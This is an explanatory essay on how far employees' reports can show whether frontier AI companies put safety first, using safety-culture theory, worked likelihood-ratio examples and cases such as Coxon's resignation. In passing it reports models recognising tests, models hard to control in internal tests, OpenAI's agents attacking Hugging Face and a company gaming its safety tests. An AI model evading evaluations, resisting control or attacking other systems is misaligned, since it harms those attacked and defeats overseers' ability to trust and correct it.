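# Judging AI companies' safety culture from employees' reports, and motivated reasoning about company ethics

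## What it means to call an AI company ethical and safety conscious

People arguing about a frontier AI company, meaning one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, often judge the whole organisation by the word of a few people who have worked there. Defenders say, "I know people there, and they say the company takes safety seriously." Critics cite people who have left and say the opposite.

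Five such companies come up most often. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021 and, according to Global News, pledged a more safety-centred approach. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot. These companies compete with one another, so safety work can slow any of them down or reduce its sales. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes the public's negative view of AI to "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the tech industry (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). Where people distrust official statements, an insider's word carries more weight, and it helps to know what the insider is vouching for.

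### Four claims in one sentence

Saying that an AI company "takes safety seriously" can mean that its staff have good intentions, or that its leaders do. It can also mean that the organisation gives safety priority when safety conflicts with its other goals, or that the company's work makes the world safer.

Most of a company's employees can be sincere about safety even when its leaders are not. Suppose a company plans to release a new model on Monday, and the team that checks whether the model would help someone build a biological weapon asks for three more weeks. The testers and most of their colleagues are sincere, but the executives set up the team mainly to reassure customers, and they refuse the request.

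Suppose the company had better executives, who would gladly delay the launch if they heard that the testers wanted more time. The testers report to the head of product, whose bonus depends on the launch date and who decides that the remaining tests can run after release, so the request never reaches the executives. They mean well, but the organisation still puts the launch first. If the reporting line were fixed too, the executives would hear the request and wait, and the company would lose a large contract because it gave safety real priority. But if its model then turned out so good that two rivals rushed out their own with less testing than they had planned, the world would be no safer than if the company had never existed.

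Conversely, executives who care only about avoiding lawsuits might grant the three weeks if they thought the lawsuits would be expensive enough.

People who know these companies do hold such mixed views. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, coming to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and quitting about three months before writing. Zarkesh still believes that the company selects for altruistic employees and leaders, and that Amodei acts from "an immense care for the world". But Zarkesh had lost confidence that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence, which was part of the reason for leaving. Zarkesh was also uneasy about how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind.

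The philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic in November 2025 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He credits the company's leaders and employees with good intentions and thinks, without much confidence, that it is net positive for the world, but he is less sure what it would do under pressure. He wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out of the race if that became the right choice, and he is wary of any case for the company that depends on its acting well even when doing so would cripple its business. He also thinks that the technology such companies are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He wrote partly to stop people from reading too much endorsement into his taking the job, as they would if they concluded that Anthropic must be fine because someone careful works there.

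Employees can judge some parts of this better than others. They see their colleagues every day, and some of them see how executives make decisions. But whether the company makes the world safer depends on what rivals, governments and the employees themselves would have done without it, and nobody can observe that by working there. Carlsmith approaches the question by imagining the AI landscape with and without Anthropic, which he says must include imagining what all its current staff would be doing instead. A well-read outsider can probably do this about as well as he can.

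### Safety culture and safety climate

For forty years, the nuclear industry has worried about whether organisations put safety first even when production suffers. It calls this quality safety culture. The term dates from 1986, when INSAG, an advisory group of nuclear safety experts, used it in its report to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the Chernobyl accident. It spread before its meaning was settled. In the foreword to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), a later INSAG report on the idea, the agency's director general conceded that the term was still open to interpretation and that nobody had explained how to assess safety culture.

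INSAG therefore defined safety culture as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at a nuclear plant receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. The group wanted operators to declare that safety outranks production and project schedules whenever they conflict.

Seven years later the IAEA (1998) still thought that nobody had adequately summarised what the principle looks like in practice. The agency's 2016 definition, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), extends beyond nuclear plants to protection and safety in general. Other industries have their own definitions. *What is safety culture?*, from the British rail industry's safety body RSSB, lists several and finds no universal one. The plainest is "The way we do things around here", from the Confederation of British Industry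 in 1990. For an AI company, a workable definition is the shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight safety gets when it conflicts with other goals.

Before setting out detailed standards, INSAG predicted that everyone in the industry would claim to meet them: "All will say: 'But this is what we do already'." It reasoned that attitudes are intangible but leave tangible signs, which an assessor should use to test the attitudes underneath. It therefore proposed looking at fairly ordinary things, such as whether staff follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method is available, whether bonuses depend on output alone, and what managers tell people who are impatient to restart a plant when a safety problem delays it. To assess these things, someone has to know what happened when safety and output conflicted, because knowing that a company generally values safety isn't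 enough.

In *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014), Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations at MIT, explained why the traces need interpreting. He distinguished three levels of culture. The surface level consists of visible practices, which he called artifacts, including how people behave and the mood of the place. The middle level consists of the values that the organisation states and that people cite to justify what they do. The deepest level consists of unstated assumptions that a group learned from what worked in its past and that its members no longer notice. Caroline Pike, an IAEA adviser, similarly told World Nuclear News that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously" (*IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*).

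A company's stated values can contradict its underlying assumptions. Schein's example is teamwork, which most American organisations praise while rewarding individuals, because they assume that only an individual can be accountable for a result. At one such company, groups reached consensus in meetings, but the decisions didn't last. The effective managers made private deals afterwards with everyone they depended on. The phrase "safety-first company" in Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* is also a stated value, and a reader can't tell from the phrase whether it matches the company's assumptions.

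*Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, quotes Schein's advice to look for places where conduct conflicts with stated values and then work out what is driving the conduct. A consultant he knew did this by asking groups of front-line workers what the important rules were, whether it was ever all right to break one, and if so, why. Their answers to the last question revealed their assumptions. Workers in New York manholes, for instance, left off their safety glasses on hot days because the lenses steamed up and they couldn't see what they were doing. One could ask an AI company's staff the same questions about testing deadlines, since a friend's assurance that they take safety seriously doesn't answer these questions.

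Schein complained that most surveys that claim to measure culture deal with how employees feel about their organisation, and he placed climate at the surface, among the artifacts. Safety climate is what staff say at a given time about how their organisation treats safety, and it is the part of safety culture that a questionnaire can measure. A bad week or a good speech from the chief executive might shift it, while the deep assumptions, which Schein compared to a skeleton, change very slowly. Someone who says "My friends there say it's a careful place" is reporting on climate, from a tiny, non-random sample.

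Schein also doubted that a whole organisation shares a single set of assumptions about safety. He thought every organisation contained at least three subcultures. Executives think mostly about money, and one told him that he wanted "the world's best and cost effective safety program" without realising that cost was his actual concern. Engineers would build in as many defences as the budget allowed. Operators, who deal with the surprises, want good training and enough people to do the job. The subcultures at an AI company may well be different, perhaps those who train models, those who test them and those who sell them. If so, a safety researcher's account of the company's culture mostly describes the subculture of safety researchers.

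### Whether a company can be trusted

Some people who work on AI safety think it is confused to ask whether a company is ethical, because a company is not the kind of thing one can trust or distrust. It consists of executives, staff, directors, investors and outside contractors, who each influence different decisions. Anthropic, for example, says that its board of directors selects the leadership, which hires and manages the employees. It also says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of five people with no financial stake in the company, can select and remove a share of the board that will grow to a majority. Someone who says "I trust Anthropic" could mean any of these people.

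This seems right as a complaint about loose talk, since you can't infer anything about an investor from an engineer's honesty. But the company does make decisions, such as whether to release a model or hold it back, and whether to support a law or lobby against it. An outsider can ask how well its past statements and conduct predict those decisions, and can reasonably call the company untrustworthy if its statements predict them badly. People judge whether governments keep their treaties in much the same way, without supposing that a government is a person.

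The reply does not show that a company is trustworthy because its people are. Suppose that three directors, Ana, Ben and Carla, vote on whether to delay a model. Each will vote for delay only if they believe that the model is dangerous and that a delay would help. Ana believes both. Ben believes that the model is dangerous but that a delay would achieve nothing. Carla believes that a delay would help if the model were dangerous, but she doesn't think it is. Two of the three therefore think the model is dangerous, and two think a delay would help with a dangerous model, but the board votes two to one for release. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. All three directors voted honestly, yet a friend who had heard most of the board call the model dangerous would have wrongly predicted a delay.

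A prediction also has to be about a particular behavior, and preferably compare the company with another. Someone might be confident that a company will publish its safety tests but have no idea whether it would hold back its best model while a rival released its own. Both admirers and critics obscure this difference when they simply call a company "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy".

Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2025, the host asked him how much people should worry that Anthropic would disappoint them as, in the host's view, OpenAI had. Karnofsky warned against trusting any AI company because of a single pledge or governance mechanism. He recommended looking at everything a company has done, comparing it with other companies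 that are trying to succeed commercially, and giving more weight to how its people have made decisions than to how they talk. He said that anyone who can't do that should just not trust any AI company.

Karnofsky was comfortable making the bet himself, and mentioned that he had an advantage because he knows Anthropic's founders "extremely well". His listeners don't have that advantage in judging what the leaders intend. But he also said that nobody needs to be inside the company to form a view, because the news already contains plenty of information. This is a notable concession from an employee about how much employees' word should count.

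### The kinds of report

Most praise from current staff at AI companies is given in private conversation, but some is on the record. Karnofsky said that he would take a recruit through a list of twenty things Anthropic had done that showed serious responsibility compared with its competitors. Current staff also criticise their employers in public. Palazzolo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI and Anthropic Execs at the Center of the Pentagon Action* that current and former OpenAI employees raised concerns on social media in March 2026 about the company's agreement with the Pentagon.

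Resignations get more attention. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week that February. Some said farewell on social media, one wrote an opinion piece for the *New York Times*, and Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, posted a two-page letter. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This may be an example of Schein's gap between stated values and conduct, but Sharma named no decision, and Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma later explained in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and hadn't expected so many people to read the letter. A farewell to colleagues is hard to treat as testimony about how the company handles risk.

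Other employees who leave do mean to accuse their company. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reported in September that the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic, alarmed by what he saw there over three years. Fortune (2026) described AI company employees who were speaking out and asking former colleagues to consider whether they wanted to keep working on the technology.

An open letter spreads the risk among its many signers, but some of them might not have chosen its wording. A leak reveals something written for colleagues. Landymore's article, for example, covers an internal message by Tom Cunningham of OpenAI. Such messages may be franker than public statements, but whoever leaks one has selected it from all the others. A staff survey measures climate by putting the same questions to everyone, including people who would never write a letter or call a journalist.

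A first-hand report is a statement by someone about what they saw or did themselves. A second-hand report is a statement about what someone else said they saw or believe. Remarks about knowing people at the company are usually second-hand, and so is a journalist's paraphrase of unnamed employees, although a good journalist will have asked follow-up questions and a friend usually hasn't. How much either kind should change an outsider's view depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. To estimate that ratio, the listener must first know what the employee claimed, and with a second-hand report they often can't tell. For example, an engineer might correctly tell a friend that the people on her team care a great deal about safety. The friend later tells someone else that the company takes safety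 seriously, and the new listener hears a prediction about what its executives would do if a launch were due on Monday and testing needed three more weeks.

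## How much an employee's report should change an outsider's mind

When an employee praises a company's safety culture, the listener has to compare how likely that praise would be at a careful company with how likely it would be at a careless one. The ratio of these probabilities is the likelihood ratio. People at a careless company might praise its safety culture nearly as often as people at a careful one, and if so the listener has learned very little.

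### A worked example

Suppose a company is either careful, meaning it puts safety first when safety conflicts with its other goals, or careless, and an outsider thinks these equally likely. Suppose too that 90% of staff at a careful company would praise its approach to safety if asked, and that 70% would at a careless one. These numbers are only for illustration, since nobody knows the real rates. The rate at a careless company could be as high as 70% because most people there have nothing to do with launch decisions, and they may well like and admire their colleagues.

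Suppose an outsider asks one randomly chosen employee at each of 100 careful companies and 100 careless ones, and hears praise at 90 of the careful companies and 70 of the careless ones. Of the 160 companies that get praise, 90 (56%) are careful, so one favourable report should raise the outsider's belief that a company is careful from 50% to 56%. Of the 40 companies that get complaints, only 10 are careful, so one unfavourable report should lower that belief from 50% to 25%.

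The outsider can do the same calculation with odds, starting at 1 to 1 and multiplying by the likelihood ratio. For praise the ratio is 90/70, or about 1.29, which gives odds of 9 to 7. For a complaint it is 10/30, which gives odds of 1 to 3. Someone who was already 80% sure that the company was careful would go up to 84% after praise and down to 57% after a complaint.

The complaint changes the outsider's belief more here because the assumed rates make it three times as common at careless companies, not because bad news is more credible in itself. If staff at careful companies held their employers to high standards and 20% of them complained, one complaint would lower the outsider's belief only to 40%.

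The table keeps the rate of praise at a careful company at 90% and varies the rate at a careless one. The outsider always starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company is careful.

| Staff who praise a careless company | Belief after one favourable report | Belief after one unfavourable report | Belief after ten independent favourable reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69% | 14% | over 99.9% |
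| 70% | 56% | 25% | 92% |
| 85% | 51% | 40% | 64% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two people can both believe that an employee's praise for a company's safety culture is honest and still disagree about what it shows, if one of them thinks that staff at almost any AI company would say the same.

The outsider might instead hear the verdict from the employee's friend, who reports 30% of bad verdicts as good, perhaps because he likes the company or thinks a complaint is too minor to pass on. Praise then reaches the outsider from 93% of careful companies and 79% of careless ones, and raises the outsider's belief that the company is careful only to 54%. A complaint still lowers that belief to 25%, because the friend never invents one. If the go-between dislikes the company and reports 30% of good verdicts as bad, a complaint lowers belief only to 42%, while praise raises it as much as if the employee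 had spoken directly.

Ten favourable reports from people who formed their views separately would raise the outsider's belief to about 92%. If the ten are repeating what one colleague told them, the outsider has only one report, and belief stays at 56%. Reports from ten friends at the same company will usually fall somewhere between, because the friends have different jobs but eat lunch together and hear the same speeches from the chief executive.

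Outsiders can also read too much into a favourable majority. If seven of ten independent employees praise the company and three complain, belief that the company is careful should fall to about 18%, because that is the mixture to expect from a careless company.

All of this assumes that the outsider picked the employees at random. A careful company with 2,000 staff would still have 200 people who'd complain if asked, so a public complaint from one of them is much weaker evidence than the 25% suggests. Finding some employees who admire the company also shows little, for the same reason.

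### What makes a good witness

The rates in the example depend on who is speaking and how they know. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume argued that we believe witnesses because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. He thought we should believe them less when they contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have a stake in what they say, or speak hesitantly or too emphatically.

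The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody could have checked by experience how often reports match the facts, because most of what anyone knows about that comes from other people's reports. He concluded that we have to give testimony some trust by default. On this view, if an engineer says that the testers asked for three more weeks, an outsider should believe her unless there is some reason not to. But the default covers only what she said, not the listener's inference that her company is careful. Even someone who starts from trust can count a large shareholding in the company as a reason for doubt.

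An employee's sincerity matters less than people tend to think. In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey imagined a schoolteacher who privately rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils still learn the truth. Lackey argued that hearers learn from what speakers say rather than what they believe, so the statement needs to be reliable. Likewise, a cynical compliance officer who reads out an accurate test log is a better witness to the tests than a devoted engineer who never saw them.

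American federal courts have rules for the same problems. An ordinary witness may testify only about what she knows personally. Courts also generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement that someone made outside the court and that a party offers as proof that it is true. Nobody can cross-examine the original speaker, who may have seen badly, remembered badly, lied, or meant something else. If the statement passed through several people, each person's statement needs its own exception to the rule.

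One exception to the hearsay rule is for statements against interest. If the original speaker is unavailable, a court may admit a statement so damaging to her finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. People often mix damaging admissions with remarks that help them, and in *Williamson v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court held that the exception covers only the damaging parts.

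The friend's praise in the example was still some evidence, so an outsider need not exclude hearsay as a court would. But an outsider can use the court's rules to find the right questions to ask, such as whether the speaker witnessed what they describe.

Specificity also makes a report stronger evidence. If an engineer says that in March the head of product overruled the testers and released a model on a Monday, dozens of colleagues could contradict her. She would be unlikely to say it if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is high. Colleagues can't contradict a claim like "they take safety seriously" because it isn't clear what would count against it.

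### How sincere staff can be wrong

An honest employee may not know how her company handled a safety issue. Big AI companies divide work among many teams and restrict access to sensitive projects, so someone who improves the chatbot's French may learn from the news about a dispute over testing the model for biological weapons risks. If she sincerely repeats a colleague's claim that the tests went fine, she adds no evidence to what the colleague knew, although her friends outside the company may count her as a second source.

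The people closest to a danger can also be wrong about it. The best-known study of how this happens is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which the sociologist Diane Vaughan wrote after years of studying the records. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, but that their standard for acceptable risk had shifted without their noticing. Many people had believed that the managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

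Engineers first found hot gas damage to a seal in 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, though the design was not supposed to allow any. They studied the damage, decided that the seal still had a margin of safety, and flew again. Later flights brought more damage and more studies, and each safe return seemed to confirm that some damage was normal. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers overruled them. Vaughan called the long drift that led to this decision the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal what they would once have treated as a warning. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 found much the same pattern in how NASA had treated foam breaking off the fuel tank.

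If someone had asked a booster engineer in 1984 whether NASA took the seals seriously, he could have said yes and pointed to a stack of reviews. Normalisation like this is a problem for an outsider who relies on staff reports. It raises the rate of praise at a careless company towards the rate at a careful one without anybody lying, and the last row of the table shows the effect.

Something similar could be happening at AI companies. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic, said in an Axios interview (Mills 2026, *Scoop*) that models' awareness of being tested had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". That would be normalisation if staff just got used to it instead of redesigning their tests, but we can't tell from his remark which they did.

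### The promise to stay behind the frontier

Some staff, funders and supporters of Anthropic once believed that the company had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. The belief mattered because it answered the obvious objection to a safety-minded company building dangerous technology. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the best version outperformed its peers on most common tests. Some people felt betrayed, and others denied that Anthropic had ever made such a promise.

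Anthropic's public statements were weaker than a promise. The company had written that it did not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress. Amodei had said on a podcast that it shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building far bigger models than anyone else, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". Meanwhile, a leaked pitch to investors predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

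The stronger version came from private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, said Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment not to "meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, remembered a more detailed version, in which Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move first.

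Anthropic staff gave differing accounts of whether the company had implied it wouldn't advance the state of the art. Some had told outsiders that it had. Others said this had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been a strategic priority for a time. One employee, who had looked into the company's strategy before joining, never got the impression that it would hold back.

Moskovitz is a good witness to his own conversation, but he reported an impression. He would almost certainly have come away believing Amodei had made a promise if Amodei had made one, though he might easily have believed the same if Amodei had only described what the company was then inclined to do. His report therefore does little to show which Amodei did. It is strong evidence that Amodei said something of the kind, especially since Branwen formed a similar view in a separate conversation. The number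 of other people who believed there was a promise adds little evidence, because many got the belief from staff, who may well have got it from Amodei.

The wording also matters, because Branwen's version limits only what the company releases, not what it trains, so it fits the pitch to investors better than a general promise not to push the frontier would. People also dispute whether Claude 3 broke even the strong version, since on most tests it did only slightly better than a model OpenAI had released a year earlier.

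It seems most likely that Amodei led at least two well-informed people to expect restraint in releases, and that others turned this into a promise as they repeated it. If so, Anthropic isn't entirely innocent, because a company that raises money to build a technology it calls dangerous ought to notice when an investor misunderstands its plans. But the evidence bears on how candid its leaders were. It can't show that Anthropic broke a commitment, because nobody has produced one.

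### Coxon's resignation and the replies

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic, in a post that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He told Mills that only four months of that were at Anthropic, so he is a much better witness about OpenAI than about Anthropic.

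Coxon's most famous claim was that those who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". On its own, this is a second-hand report of what other people believe. But two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic replied in public, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the more senior ones are more concerned.

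Hubinger's reply is first-hand evidence of his own fears, but he confirmed less than Coxon had claimed. Ten years is a good deal longer than the end of the decade, and Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with the company acting irresponsibly.

Such fears also show little about any company's safety culture. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Someone with these fears could work at a careful company or a careless one, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

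Coxon's description of Anthropic's conduct was much milder than the headlines. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future, saying "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere, according to the Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, similarly understood him to be complaining that the safety work is inadequate to the pressure on it, not that it is fake.

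These concessions deserve some weight because they don't help his case. But they shouldn't reassure anyone very much, because a pretraining researcher could spend four months at a company that was cutting corners and never notice.

According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told WIRED that people at Anthropic talk about the "endgame" and "crunch time", and that these were literal quotations. He can vouch for those phrases, but when he says there is a "consensus" that the next year or two will be decisive, he is summarising the views of many people, most of whom he can't have asked.

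His sincerity is the easiest thing to judge. He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, and people rarely give up that much money for a view they don't hold. The sacrifice is evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. He did keep his shares in OpenAI. In November 2026, a Stanford professor asked him why, and he answered, "I like money, bro", and agreed that it was blood money (NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*). This makes him seem less selfless but hardly less credible, since his accusations against OpenAI could lower the value of his own shares. At the same event, he said he wasn't sure that leaving had been right and that he might go back.

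His reports are weakest on specifics. He named no private decision that either company got wrong, and the incidents he cited, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, were already public. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. An outsider can therefore check most of his argument without trusting him.

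Hubinger supplied the more useful testimony. He wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to get AI systems far more capable than people to act as people intend, and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one. He leads some of that work and still had a job to lose, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Following *Williamson*, an outsider should give this admission extra credit, but give no extra credit to the friendlier remarks around it, such as that Anthropic is trying its best or that its present models pose little risk. One would expect an employee to make those remarks whether or not they were true.

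Even Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan should be given somewhat less weight, because Hubinger was probably taking less of a risk than someone at a more secretive company would have. Anthropic's leaders often warn about the dangers of AI, and Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Some people also suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. That suspicion is somewhat plausible for the claim that "AI could kill all humans", but a company gains nothing obvious when a senior researcher admits that it has no plan.

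As evidence about the four claims, the episode mildly supports the good intentions of Anthropic's staff, and perhaps of its leaders. Coxon's prediction about whether the organisation would put safety first under pressure was based on incentives, and anyone could have made it. His main disagreement was about whether the race these companies are running makes the world safer, which an insider is little better placed to judge than an outsider. Zarkesh left Anthropic partly over the same question.

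### Unnamed sources

In 2024 a company called Gladstone AI wrote a report for the US State Department on the dangers of AI. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and passed on some employees' private worries without naming the people or their companies. TIME described several of these worries. One person thought their company was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down. Another thought their company couldn't adequately contain the human-level AI it expected to build soon. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one company judged that it was gaming its safety tests.

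These complaints are about whether the organisations gave safety priority, and they are more specific than Coxon's. But Gladstone removed the companies' names, the detail an outsider most needs. Suppose there are four companies, each independently as likely to be careful as careless, and a random employee at a random one complains. With the rates from the worked example, the probability that any particular company is careful falls from 50% to only 44%, rather than to 25% as it would for a named company. The report is therefore stronger evidence that there were problems somewhere in the industry in 2024 than that any particular company had them.

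The figure of 200 covers everyone Gladstone consulted, not just critics. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, described the project as a sort of "clearing house" for researchers who weren't convinced that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. A complaint reported in TIME has passed from an employee to Gladstone and then to a journalist, and at each step someone chose what to pass on. The most striking remark in the coverage came from Edouard Harris, Jeremie's co-author on the report, who said that people at the frontier had described a game of Russian roulette in which each harmless pull of the trigger is taken as a reason to pull it again. That description is close to what Vaughan found at NASA, but Harris was paraphrasing unnamed people.

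Two years later, in November, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Her account draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some inside the companies and some outside. They said the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that people were arguing over whether to keep them in-house or stop training new ones. Some feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become.

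This account is better than a friend's summary, and it names two companies. But an outsider still can't tell how many of the sources had seen the tests or which company each complaint was about, so it doesn't help decide which of the two is more careful. It also leaves out the other three companies.

The part about executives is a fear about what they will do. Their conduct so far had, if anything, suggested the opposite, since staff thought the models too dangerous to release and the companies had not released them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both companies have an interest in saying such things, but a delay is at least a specific event that other people could confirm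 or deny. Delaying a model doesn't show that safety came first, however, because a model that nobody can control might also be a bad product, which a company that cared only about money would hold back too.

Two dozen sources should count for less than two dozen independent complaints. Some of them probably work together and had discussed the same tests. Employees with safety worries are also more likely to talk to a reporter than colleagues who think everything is fine. If all 24 sources were treated as independent, each at the 3 to 1 of the worked example, they would give odds of about 280 billion to 1 that the companies were careless, which is far more certainty than a news story can justify.

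## Which employees speak and which stay silent

The two dozen people who talked to Mills came from an industry that employs thousands. To interpret the number of critics, an outsider needs to know how many people could have spoken and how likely each was to do so.

Suppose a company has 2,000 employees who each decide independently whether to denounce it in public, and that 0.2% would do so if the company were careful and 0.5% if it were careless (these rates are again invented). A careful company would then have four public critics on average, and a careless one ten. The chance of at least one critic is about 98% at the careful company and over 99.99% at the careless one, so an outsider who hears only that somebody has denounced the company learns almost nothing about whether it is careful.

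Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that a company is careless, then learns that exactly ten of its 2,000 employees have spoken out. An employee is 2.5 times as likely to speak out at a careless company as at a careful one, so the ten critics multiply the odds of carelessness by about 9,500. Each of the other 1,990 employees is slightly more likely to stay silent at a careful company (99.8% against 99.5%), and together their silence divides those odds by about 400. The result is odds of about 24 to 1 that the company is careless.

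| Public critics among 2,000 staff | Odds after counting them |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 160 to 1 that the company is careful |
| 4 | about 10 to 1 that it is careful |
| 6 | 1.7 to 1 that it is careful |
| 7 | 1.5 to 1 that it is careless |
| 10 | about 24 to 1 that it is careless |

A single critic looks so good for the company in the table because the outsider is assumed to know that the other 1,999 people stayed silent. Someone who has only read one resignation letter doesn't know how many others stayed silent.

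The size of the company matters just as much. With 5,000 staff, a careful company would average ten critics and a careless one 25, so the same count of ten would be about 350 times as likely at the careful company. This calculation also assumes that the critics speak out independently, which isn't true of ten people from one team who quit over one dispute.

Nobody knows how often employees speak up or stay silent, and it depends on much more than how careful a company is. The reports that reach us are not a fair sample of those that people could make. This distortion is called a selection effect, and at an AI company it starts before anyone is hired.

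### Who joins and who stays

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that organisations fill up with similar people. People apply to places they expect to like, managers hire those who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. People who think it is wrong to build powerful AI mostly don't apply to companies that build it, so this selection inflates employees' praise at all of them. The effect is probably strongest at companies known for safety. A recruit who chose Anthropic for its reputation can tell friends in her first week that the company is careful, before she has seen it make any decisions.

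Hiring can also inflate the blame a company receives. A company that recruits people who worry about catastrophe will employ more people who notice and mind when a launch takes priority over testing. If employees at xAI or Meta make fewer public complaints about catastrophic risk, one possible reason is that fewer of them think about it.

Departures then move critics from the current staff to the former staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff who worked on the risks of AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, had left by that August. If the more worried staff left, those who remained would sound calmer even if nothing had improved. Outsiders will therefore hear too much praise if they ask only current staff and too much blame if they ask only former staff.

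Kokotajlo admitted that he couldn't speak to everyone's reasons for resigning. Staff working to make the models more capable were also leaving OpenAI, often for rivals or their own start-ups, so the departures of safety staff suggest a safety problem only if they were unusually frequent. Lawfare found the safety departures hard to attribute to company politics, because a leading researcher who worried about AI risk arguably had no better place to work than OpenAI. That was a fair point about people who ran large safety teams there in 2024, but it is weaker now that several companies offer similar work.

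Staying at a company isn't an endorsement of it either. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises interviews in which both men explained their reasons. An outsider could easily have counted Nanda as a supporter of his company and Ladish as a critic of his, although they mainly disagree about where they can be useful.

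### Who is allowed to speak

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an indefinite non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

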